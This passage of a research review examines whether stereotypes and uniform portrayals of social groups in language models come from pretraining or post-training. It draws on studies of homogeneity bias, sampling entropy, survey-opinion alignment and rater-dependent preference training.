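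The study shows very little about stereotypes because all four averages are near zero, which left no bias to trace to a source. No published study appears to have run the same kind of swap on social stereotypes with a test that detects them.

### Reinforcement learning on models with known pretraining data

Researchers can also separate the effects of the two stages by controlling the pretraining text. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included solved problems in distinct formats. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. In nearly every case, the model soon wrote almost all its solutions in one of the pretraining formats.

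Reinforcement learning did not always favor the base model's most common format. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in a format called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in another called TinyGSM, but after training it used TinyGSM almost exclusively. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial mix was similar but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant, even though TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. A model with a billion parameters ended up writing its solutions in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. In each case, reinforcement learning amplified a format from pretraining, but counting the base model's outputs would not have shown which one.

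The loss of variety was partly avoidable, because it also depended on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a β of 1,000, one model used a single format throughout, while with a β of 100 it kept some solutions in a second format and solved about as many problems.

When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, it at first used both single and double quotation marks around the comments in its programs. Reinforcement learning made it settle on one style, although both work equally well and equal rewards should in theory have left the mix unchanged. This is more relevant to stereotypes than the results on formats, because the same kind of drift could turn a 70/30 split between female and male nurses into 100/0 with no reward for either. It is unknown whether this happens in stories, and reinforcement learning applied directly to the Olmo 3 base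 model left 93% of its variety intact.

### Reward models also start from base models

Pretraining can also affect RLHF through the reward model, which developers usually build by further training a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models by having them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way.

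The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

A reward model that shares the base model's associations would strengthen rather than correct them. Christian and colleagues studied broad values, so it is still unclear whether a reward model would also inherit, say, a preference for stories about female nurses.

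### The closest evidence on social stereotypes

Several studies trace stereotypes back to pretraining without swapping the fine-tuning data. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, Yahia and colleagues found that scores on the sentence tests CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. They also compared the scores with a measure of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

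ln [P(both words) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word))].

The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the pretraining text linked the group more closely to the stereotyped word than to its opposite. This correlation was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps and persisted through post-training.

They also examined the models' internal activations. Adding noise to the word for a social group, such as "Italy" in a sentence about lazy Italians, disrupts the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, and putting the original activations back restores it. Activations from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own did, and vice versa. The two versions therefore seem to represent the association in much the same way.

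Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining, but their own results suggest this would not be easy. Five different mixtures of two web collections gave StereoSet scores between 61.0% and 63.5%, where 50% means no preference. For stereotypes about physical appearance, changing only the random seed moved the CrowS-Pairs score by up to 19 percentage points. However, none of these mixtures was designed to counter stereotypes. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mentioned certain professions, then repeated that part of pretraining. This reduced gender bias in a test of which person a pronoun refers to. The result is direct evidence that pretraining text is a cause of the bias, although it also shows that these pronouns were not the only cause.

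*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tracks the link between gender and occupation from the pretraining text of the first OLMo 7B to its final assistant. The table shows how far the split between men and women was from even, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (only one sex).

| Sector | Pretraining text | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
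| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model's outputs were more one-sided than its training text, so pretraining may amplify the patterns in that text. Part of the difference could come from the method, because Thaler and colleagues counted individual words in the training text but discarded any output that mentioned both sexes.

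SFT then made computing almost even and construction less male, while healthcare support went from even to about three-quarters women. SFT could have caused all three changes by multiplying the odds of a woman by between three and seven in every sector, since that would bring a mostly male sector closer to even and make an even one mostly female. The differences between occupations would then come largely from pretraining, and the overall shift towards women from post-training. Olmo 3 fits this explanation too, since Gadhia and colleagues found more women at each stage while the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

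The shift doesn't just reproduce the proportions in the fine-tuning data. In the SFT examples, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, and 72% of those near computing occupations were, yet the trained model's texts about computing were almost evenly split. Thaler and colleagues suggest that examples more balanced than the pretraining text were enough to raise the share of women. Some of the change may also come from the prompts, because the base model received unfinished sentences and the later versions received questions.

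### Whether an amplifier is also a cause

If pretraining supplies the association, changing the fine-tuning data may not remove it. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports fine-tuning three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on text edited to reduce stereotypes. The effects were inconsistent, and much of the apparent improvement may have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the edits. This does not prove that post-training is ineffective. Dierking and colleagues reversed a base model's lean by training it directly on the opposite side of a value conflict.

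Post-training can still be partly responsible for a stereotype that originates in pretraining. If post-training sharpens the base model's share of women among nurses from 70% to 97%, both stages are causes of the 97%, because the share would have stayed at 70% without the sharpening, and the same sharpening would have left an evenly split base model at 50%. It is more useful to ask what changing each stage would achieve than which stage is the real cause. A developer who only stopped the sharpening would still have a model that makes 70% of its nurses women, so an even split would also require a different base model or a reward that favours stories about men.

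## Whether low randomness explains uniform portrayals of some groups

Diversity loss makes a model's writing about every group less varied, while homogeneity bias makes its stories about some groups more alike than its stories about others. Rios-Sialer treats mode collapse and biased training data as separate causes of uniform output. If post-training makes stories about every group more alike by the same amount, it has not increased homogeneity bias.

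The same training can affect groups unequally. Suppose a base model has four plots for each of two groups. It uses them in 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of stories about the first group, and in 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of stories about the second. The chance that two random stories have different plots is about 0.75 for the first group and 0.48 for the second. Squaring all the probabilities, as in the nurse example, lowers that chance only to 0.73 for the first group but to 0.11 for the second. Sharpening could turn a moderate homogeneity bias from pretraining into a severe one. If it did, we might expect the model to choose its words less randomly when writing about the second group. Researchers have tested this.

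### Seeing other groups as all alike

People tend to see their own group as varied and the members of other groups as alike, which psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) summarizes the main explanations. People spend more time with their own group, so they see more of its differences. With less familiar people, they focus on common traits, which make strangers seem more predictable and less worrying. Seeing one's own group as varied may also be flattering.

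Members of minority and low-status groups often show the opposite pattern and see their own group as more uniform. This may strengthen solidarity, or it may reflect real differences, because people with power can ignore social norms and behave in more individual ways. People who depend on the powerful also have good reason to notice how powerful people differ from one another. As a result, both sides tend to see the dominant group as more varied. Experiments have found that people who come to see a group as more varied show less prejudice and discrimination towards it.

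A language model doesn't belong to a social group, so researchers compare its portrayals of dominant and subordinate groups. The explanation based on contact still has a rough counterpart for models, because when a group rarely appears in the training text, the model has fewer different examples of its members to learn from.

### ChatGPT's 30-word texts

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each of these eight groups in each of 13 formats, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, for a total of 52,000. They computed the embedding similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt and expressed the differences between groups in standard deviations.

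Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about men, and almost all of that difference came from texts about Hispanic Americans. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time, and a pair about women is more alike than a pair about men about 51% of the time. The racial difference is noticeable but far from making portrayals uniform, and the gender difference is negligible.

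Two of the most similar stories about African American men began "In a world divided by prejudice" and ended with a call for unity. ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the characters belonged to racial minorities, and a shared theme makes texts more alike. But the racial gap in similarity also appeared when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, and when they compared only texts about other topics, so the theme explains just part of it.

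They suggest that the training text, which they could not inspect, may contain fewer passages about minorities and more stereotyped ones. Either would mean that the bias comes from pretraining. They also note that writers seldom describe someone as a "White American" unless race is the subject. That should have made the texts about White Americans narrower, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

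*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in five models that described themselves as members of various groups. Descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less in meaning than those by other personas and contained more words typical of their group. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial and ethnic groups.

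### Models in place of human participants

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* compares models' answers with people's. This gives a reference point for how varied a fair portrayal would be, which comparing groups with one another doesn't provide. The researchers put open-ended questions to 3,200 people and to four models playing 16 identities, and collected 100 answers per group and question. Some questions were about what it is like to be, for example, a woman in America, while others were about political issues or whether a message was offensive.

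All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found similarly uniform survey answers within demographic subgroups.

This is mainly evidence of general narrowing, because the models' answers were flatter than people's for almost every identity, including White men. In the answers about being non-binary, for instance, models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Human participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they". The researchers argue that flattening does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, but this is a claim about its consequences.

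Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of the models, is a version of Llama 7B fine-tuned on examples from which its developers had removed moralizing and other signs of alignment. Its answers still varied less than people's, so safety examples aren't necessary for this lack of variety. But the model did go through SFT, the stage that removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's Think line, so the result doesn't rule out post-training as a cause.

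The researchers also asked people to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to, such as a White person answering as a Black person. They tested whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to answers from the group's own members. For the question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six measures on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

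On the political questions, the count was 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The difference disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase one more positively.

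These errors are a matter of lean because they concern whose view a model expresses. A model could give a hundred very different answers that all reflect an outsider's view. The researchers trace the problem to training text that seldom identifies its author, so a phrase such as "the Asian person" usually appears in text written about the group rather than by its members. In line with this explanation, replacing "Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, without making the output more random.

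### How predictable each word is

In a January 2025 preprint, Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested whether models choose their words less randomly when writing about marginalized groups. They used 60 computer-generated faces in matched pairs, with one face in each pair edited to look Black and the other to look White. Each model wrote 50 stories about each face. At each of the first 50 tokens, the researchers took the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens and computed the entropy,

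−Σ p log₂ p.

Entropy is 0 bits when the next token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 2 bits when four are.

In GPT-4 Turbo, entropy was significantly lower for Black people than for White people, and for women than for men. Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern. GPT-4o mini and a smaller open model, Ovis1.6, did not show it consistently, and some differences were reversed. Lee and Jeon concluded that unequal randomness might explain homogeneity bias in some models.

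The evidence that low randomness explains the uniform portrayals was weak. Average entropy in GPT-4 Turbo was about 1.06 bits per token for the dominant group and 1.04 for the marginalized group. The preprint didn't measure how similar the stories were, and relied on earlier studies to show that the bias exists.

The revised version, *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, reversed the conclusion. It measured text similarity and token entropy across six models and 200 prompt templates. Most of the models showed homogeneity bias, but entropy hardly differed between groups. If more predictable word choices caused the bias, entropy should have been lower for the groups portrayed more uniformly. This result replaces the January one and is good evidence against the simplest form of the explanation.

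### Equal entropy, unequal stories

Average token entropy can be the same for two groups even if stories about one are much more alike. Suppose the model makes one choice per story, among eight equally likely options, and that choice determines the rest of the story. For group A it chooses the plot, and for group B it chooses an adjective for the character's smile. Either choice contributes log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so a 50-token story has an average entropy of 0.06 bits per token. Suppose also that an embedding model gives a pair of stories a similarity of 0.60 if their plots differ, 0.95 if they differ in one adjective, and 1 if they are identical.

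| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Plot | One adjective |
| Average entropy per token | 0.06 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Chance that two stories have different plots | 0.88 | 0 |
| Average similarity | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Real stories contain many more choices, which makes a difference in plots even harder to detect. After sharpening, plots in the opening example varied much less for the second group than for the first, and 89% of pairs of stories about the second group shared a plot. The choice of plot contributes 1.94 bits for the first group and 0.41 for the second. Spread over 50 tokens, the difference is only 0.03 bits per token, compared with a total of about 1.05 bits per token in GPT-4 Turbo. Slightly more varied wording in stories about the second group would cancel it out.

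After post-training, the final Olmo 3 Think model's stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's, even though their wording was more varied. So although the revised study rules out a broad difference in how randomly models pick words for different groups, post-training could still have removed more plots, settings or personalities from stories about some groups than from stories about others.

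### Changing the temperature

Lee also tested the role of randomness by changing it directly, having GPT-4o mini write 3,000 stories about 60 faces at each of five temperatures. The table shows how much more similar to each other the stories about Black people were than the stories about White people, and makes the same comparison between women and men. Differences are measured in standard deviations of similarity at each temperature.

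| Temperature | Black people compared with White people | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | −0.06 | 0.26 |

The gender gap persisted at every temperature and was larger than the racial gap, whereas Lee and colleagues had found a larger racial gap in GPT-3.5. The racial gap shrank with both more and less randomness, so these results don't clearly show that more randomness helps. The gap nearly disappeared at a temperature of 1.5. But Lee also varied "top p", a setting that discards unlikely tokens and makes output less random as it falls. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the racial gap from 0.42 to 0.09.

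The results at the highest temperature are hard to interpret, because the stories became more alike overall when they should have become more varied. They may have stopped making sense, as GPT-4's answers did at a temperature of 1.4 in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. In that study, higher temperatures brought GPT-4 up to human variety on only one measure, the count of distinct word sequences, which nonsense inflates.

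These figures are also noisier than the standard errors of about 0.002 for race suggest. Both of Lee's experiments included the default settings, but the racial gap was 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other.

At temperature 0, the model always picks its most likely token, so its output has almost no randomness for any group. Both gaps were still about a third of a standard deviation, so unequal randomness can't explain them. They must come from the model's most likely stories for each face, which resemble one another more when the faces are Black or female.

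The design of the measure supports the same conclusion. Each combination of race and gender had 15 faces with 50 stories per face, so about 93% of the story pairs involved different faces. The result therefore mostly reflects how much the model adapts its story to the person in the picture, and much less how its stories vary across repeats of the same prompt.

Changing the sampling temperature can exactly undo one kind of sharpening. If post-training had squared every token's probability and rescaled the results, sampling at a temperature of 2 would restore the base model's probabilities. Since no temperature removed the gender gap, this kind of sharpening is probably not its main cause. Temperature can't undo training that changed which story is most likely, so such training could still be the cause.

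### One-word answers and the embedding objection

Nearly all of this evidence depends on embeddings, and an embedding model may have its own biases. If it learned from stereotyped text, it might place any two stories about Black women close together, whatever they describe. That bias would produce the pattern in Lee and Jeon's revised study, where texts about some groups looked more alike even though the model's token choices were equally random.

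In *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, Lee and Lai (2024) avoided embeddings by asking GPT-4 for a single word or phrase. The model completed sentences about 18 activities, such as the sport that someone named Tanisha or Brian was playing. They used 15 names for each of eight groups, collected 50 completions per name and calculated the chance that two completions differed.

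No group was consistently the most uniform. Completions for White Americans were more varied than those for each minority group in about half the activities and less varied in the other half. For commuting, the chance that two completions differed was 0.40 for Black Americans and 0.13 for White Americans. For reading, it was 0.70 for Black Americans and 0.77 for White Americans. Averaged over all 18 activities, the chance was 0.54 for Black Americans, 0.53 for Hispanic Americans, 0.51 for White Americans and 0.50 for Asian Americans.

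Lee and Lai then changed "person" to "individual" in the prompts. Only 7 of 72 group differences stayed within the expected margin of error, which they interpret as a sign that homogeneity bias is brittle. Their test probably exaggerates the instability. They resampled their data 1,000 times to estimate uncertainty, then seem to have calculated effect sizes as if the resamples were 1,000 independent observations. For sports, White and Black Americans scored 0.72 and 0.67, with margins of error that overlapped widely, yet the reported effect was a large 1.31 standard deviations, with a margin of only about 0.1. Few effects could stay within such a narrow margin when the test is repeated. The lack of a consistent direction across activities is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

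One-word answers also leave out much of what makes stories alike. If a model tends to write about overcoming prejudice whenever a character is Black, a question about sports won't reveal it. When Lee and Lai used broader prompts that didn't fix the activity, completions about men were consistently more varied than those about women, but there was still no consistent difference by race.

The embedding objection is stronger for gender than for race. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with six other embedding methods, and texts about racial minorities were more alike with all six. The gender gap among Asian and White Americans reversed with two. Agreement among embedding models isn't conclusive, because they may have learned the same biases from similar text. A better check would be to have people rate how similar the stories are, with names and group labels removed.

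### The missing base models

None of these studies compares a base model with its post-trained version, so they can't show whether post-training created, widened or preserved the differences between groups. Suppose post-training raises the average similarity of stories from 0.40 to 0.70 for one group and from 0.45 to 0.75 for another. The stories within each group are now much more alike, but the gap between the groups is still 0.05. If the second group's figure rises to 0.85 instead, post-training has tripled the gap. A study of only the post-trained model would find homogeneity bias in both cases.

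In Fuentes and Mueller's comparison, post-training barely changed the order of the groups' expertise scores, with exceptions such as a lower score for White users in Gemma 2 9B. The scores shifted considerably more between occupations than between demographic groups. Homogeneity bias might be just as stable, but these scores can't show whether it is, because a user's perceived expertise is too different from the variety of stories. Researchers could measure homogeneity bias directly by running Lee and colleagues' prompts on Olmo 3 at every stage.

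## What happens to the range of opinions and values

Researchers can use opinion surveys to measure a model's lean and spread without embeddings. They can compare its answers with those that members of each social group gave in large polls, to see whether it has moved towards one group's views, lost the disagreement found within every group, or both.

### Survey answers from early OpenAI models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls on topics such as guns, privacy and religion. They took the probability that a model gave to each answer letter rather than sampling answers, left out the option of refusing, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

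They then calculated how far this probability would have to move along the scale of answers to match a group's. On a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all" with four answers, moving everything from the first answer to the second counts as one step, and moving it to the last counts as three. For a question with N answers, the score is

1 − (average number of steps ÷ (N − 1)).

A score of 1 means the model and the group divide their answers identically. The table shows average scores for three OpenAI models when the prompt named no group. Davinci is the base model, and only text-davinci-003 went through RLHF.

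| Group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift in models' opinions towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift is relative, because text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did. Its match score fell by 0.057 for very liberal people and by 0.111 for very conservative people. The lean also began to change without RLHF, since text-davinci-002, which was trained without it, already matched liberals better than conservatives.

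Much of the general fall probably comes from the model's answers becoming less varied. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, even on subjects that divide Americans. To see which group's answers it favored, the researchers adjusted each political group's survey results so that the most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers resembled the adjusted results for liberals and moderates. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden about 99% of the time, although real Democrats were divided.

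However, a model can score well by spreading its probability evenly across the answers. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers on a scale, a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that gives every answer equal probability scores 0.83. This may be why ada, the smaller of the two OpenAI base models, had the highest score of all nine models with every ideological and income group. Some of the base models' apparent advantage could therefore come from spreading probability across the answers rather than from predicting people's opinions accurately.

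AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta, which the researchers classed as tuned on human feedback, was an exception. It behaved much like the base models, so training on feedback doesn't have to produce the change seen in OpenAI's models. The groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the raters the company had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. That fits the idea that raters pass on their views, but the researchers warn that OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for these particular models.

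They also tested steerability, or how faithfully a model adopts a perspective when told to. On 500 contentious questions, they described one of 22 groups to the model in three ways and kept whichever description worked best. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but by similar amounts for all groups, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

### Groups without dissenters

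*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* shows how uniform a group's opinions become when a model answers on its behalf. The researchers took 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to adopt each combination as a persona and answer questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration.

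On abortion, more than 95% of responses were the same in 40% of the real subgroups. That share was 80% in the subgroups simulated by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, 40% with Llama 3.1 70B, and 30% with Llama 3.1 8B. On immigration, it was 30% for the real subgroups and close to 100% for every model except the smallest.

The real gap is probably wider than these figures. The survey had 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per subgroup, and a subgroup with one member is always unanimous, which raises the average agreement. In the average subgroup, two random answers on abortion matched with a probability of 0.70. Weighting the subgroups by size lowered this to 0.44.

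The paper explains the uniformity with a calculation. Suppose 60% of a group holds one view and 40% another, and a model earns a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member. If the model gives the two answers in the same proportions as the group, it scores 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, on average. If it always gives the majority view, it scores 60%. A model that maximizes matches should therefore never give the minority view.

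This argument fits some kinds of reward training, but the paper applies it to next-word prediction, which instead favours matching the true proportions. The study includes no base models, so it can't show at which stage the minority views disappeared.

One of the abortion results resembles stereotyping more closely than the lack of variety does. When a persona specified sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as did half the real respondents. After the researchers added religion and combined the subgroups in their true proportions, GPT-4's most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Only 23% of respondents held that view. The model's answers may reflect a stereotype of what religious people believe. The paper suggests combining detailed personas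 as a way to recover variety. In this case, doing so made the overall answers more varied but the most common answer less representative of real respondents.

### Differences within and between simulated people

Even a varied set of answers may not represent different people. Suppose 100 simulated people each answer "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability, while in a second population 50 people always answer "yes" and 50 always answer "no". In both populations, answers from two different people differ about half the time. We can tell the populations apart only by asking the same people more than once. Those in the first will often change their answers, because they are all copies of one undecided person.

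Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, built their experiments around this distinction. In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they associated with 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and did so twice. The researchers measured how different the two colours from one person looked, and how different the colours from different people looked. For each word, the diversity score is the average of

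|difference within one person − difference between people| ÷ √2.

The score is 0 if the variation between people is no greater than the variation within each person. Human participants scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower.

The other task asked which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few models reached these levels, and none of those were preference-trained. The models also generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that this is because developers train models to be especially careful about politics.

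Preference-trained models were generally less diverse than their counterparts on both tasks. The exceptions were mainly the two Gemma models, whose preference-trained versions were sometimes equally or more diverse. The average effect was −0.495 on the colour score and −0.079 on the probability of several concepts. If the colour effect is in the same units as the human score, preference training accounts for only a small part of the gap between models and people.

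These results provide little evidence about base models. The only one in the study, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped it from both tasks. The remaining comparison is between instruction-tuned and preference-trained models, so it can't detect any variety lost during SFT. One of the models supposedly without preference training had already gone through a form of reinforcement learning.

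Describing a person in the prompt didn't make the simulated people answer like distinct individuals either. The researchers gave some simulated people a race, gender, hometown, age and occupation, and gave others an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, either intact or with its words scrambled. The irrelevant text raised diversity more than the personal descriptions did. The models' answers did vary, since the models agreed with one another no more often than human participants did, but the variation seldom formed the distinct points of view found among people.

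### Views that don't fit the group

Many people hold opinions that are unusual for their group. In Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested whether models can express the views of such people, which connects the range of opinions directly to stereotypes.

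Each persona combined a stated view with a demographic group (liberals, conservatives, Black people, white people, women or men). Some views were more common in the group than outside it, such as a liberal favouring a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Others were less common, such as a liberal supporting higher military spending. Models wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stated view or the opposite one. Its labels agreed closely with those of human raters.

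Across seven models, 88% of the statements written for a persona supported the view given in the prompt when that view was typical of the persona's group, and 78% did when it was not. The gap was largest for political personas, at almost 17 percentage points. Some models wrote the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt specified the opposite one.

Six of the models come from the Llama 2 family, in two sizes, each with three kinds of training. The table averages their results over both sizes and all three topics. The last column shows how much the statements for the same persona differed in meaning, measured by embedding distance.

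| Training | View only, no group named | View typical of the group | View unusual for the group | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.1% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 0.53 |
| SFT and DPO | 87.8% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 0.45 |
| RLHF | 90.3% | 89.6% | 79.6% | 0.38 |

Variety fell from the top row of the table to the bottom, but models followed unusual views more often. The gap between typical and unusual views stayed at 10 to 11 points, when it should have widened if lost variety pushed personas back towards the group stereotype. GPT-3.5 was by far the least varied model, at 0.19. It showed almost no gap for race and gender, but a gap of more than 16 points for politics.

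Models trained with SFT failed 1.6 times as often on unusual views as on typical ones, and those trained with RLHF failed almost twice as often. Better instruction-following removed many errors, but a larger share of the remaining ones matched stereotypes. This can also happen on BBQ.

Lower variety is itself a drawback, because it left personas with fewer ways of holding the requested opinion. Liu and colleagues measured variety only among statements that supported that opinion. A model might correctly have every liberal hawk support military spending, but give all of them the same reason. The improvement in steerability was also uneven, with the RLHF models gaining most on views associated with liberals and women.

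The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, because Meta trained the RLHF models on different data from the other four. It also includes no base model. However, the study casts doubt on how far survey results carry over to writing. Models were easier to steer towards the view they favoured in multiple-choice questions only 51.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. The lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in survey answers may therefore not appear in a model's essays or stories.

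### Predicting how people behave

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of base and post-trained models with people. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments in which 208,021 participants made nearly 26 million responses. The tasks include gambling, economic games, word recognition, logical reasoning and moral dilemmas. The researchers gave each model the transcript of a session and measured the probability it assigned to the participant's next response.

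Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family the gap grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also improved over the same period, so the growing gap doesn't mean pretraining stopped capturing human behaviour.

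Lost variety is an obvious possible cause of a poor score on this measure. The measure is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual response), so it heavily penalizes near-certainty when people's responses vary. Accuracy, the share of responses that match the model's most likely answer, has no such penalty. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% and one that gives it 99% are both 70% accurate, but the second has a much worse average.

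| Model | Probability of A | Average penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| Sharpened | 97% | 1.07 | 70% |
| Reversed | 30% | 0.95 | 30% |

Sharpening raises the penalty but leaves accuracy unchanged, because A is still the most likely answer. Accuracy falls only if the model favours a different answer in at least some cases. Binz and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of choices and found that post-trained models were also less accurate. The gap therefore can't come only from more deterministic answers, and post-training must also have changed which answers the models favour. The result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each change.

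A shift away from human behaviour isn't always a loss. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes, while developers train models to answer correctly. A model that had unlearned a human prejudice would also look less human-like. Psych-201 consists of experiments rather than opinion polls, so it can't show which social or political views post-training makes rarer.

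Adding details about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, barely changed the predictions of either base or post-trained models, even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. So models can adjust their answers to a persona without getting any better at predicting how the person it describes will behave.

Not every kind of further training produces the gap. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on earlier experiments in the collection, predicted people's behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model on tasks it had not seen.

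### Whose feedback the model learns from

If raters pass on their views, changing the raters should change the model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated the toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias of answers to prompts about gender. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did, so judgements of what counts as a stereotype depend partly on who makes them.

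The researchers used DPO to train seven models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Answers scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness when models were trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher when they were trained on white people's ratings than on Black people's.

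Conservative and Black raters had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and white raters had. If a group finds most answers emotionally aware, its ratings contain less contrast for training to learn from, which could explain the weaker effect. The weaker effect therefore doesn't show that conservative or Black raters care less about emotional awareness.

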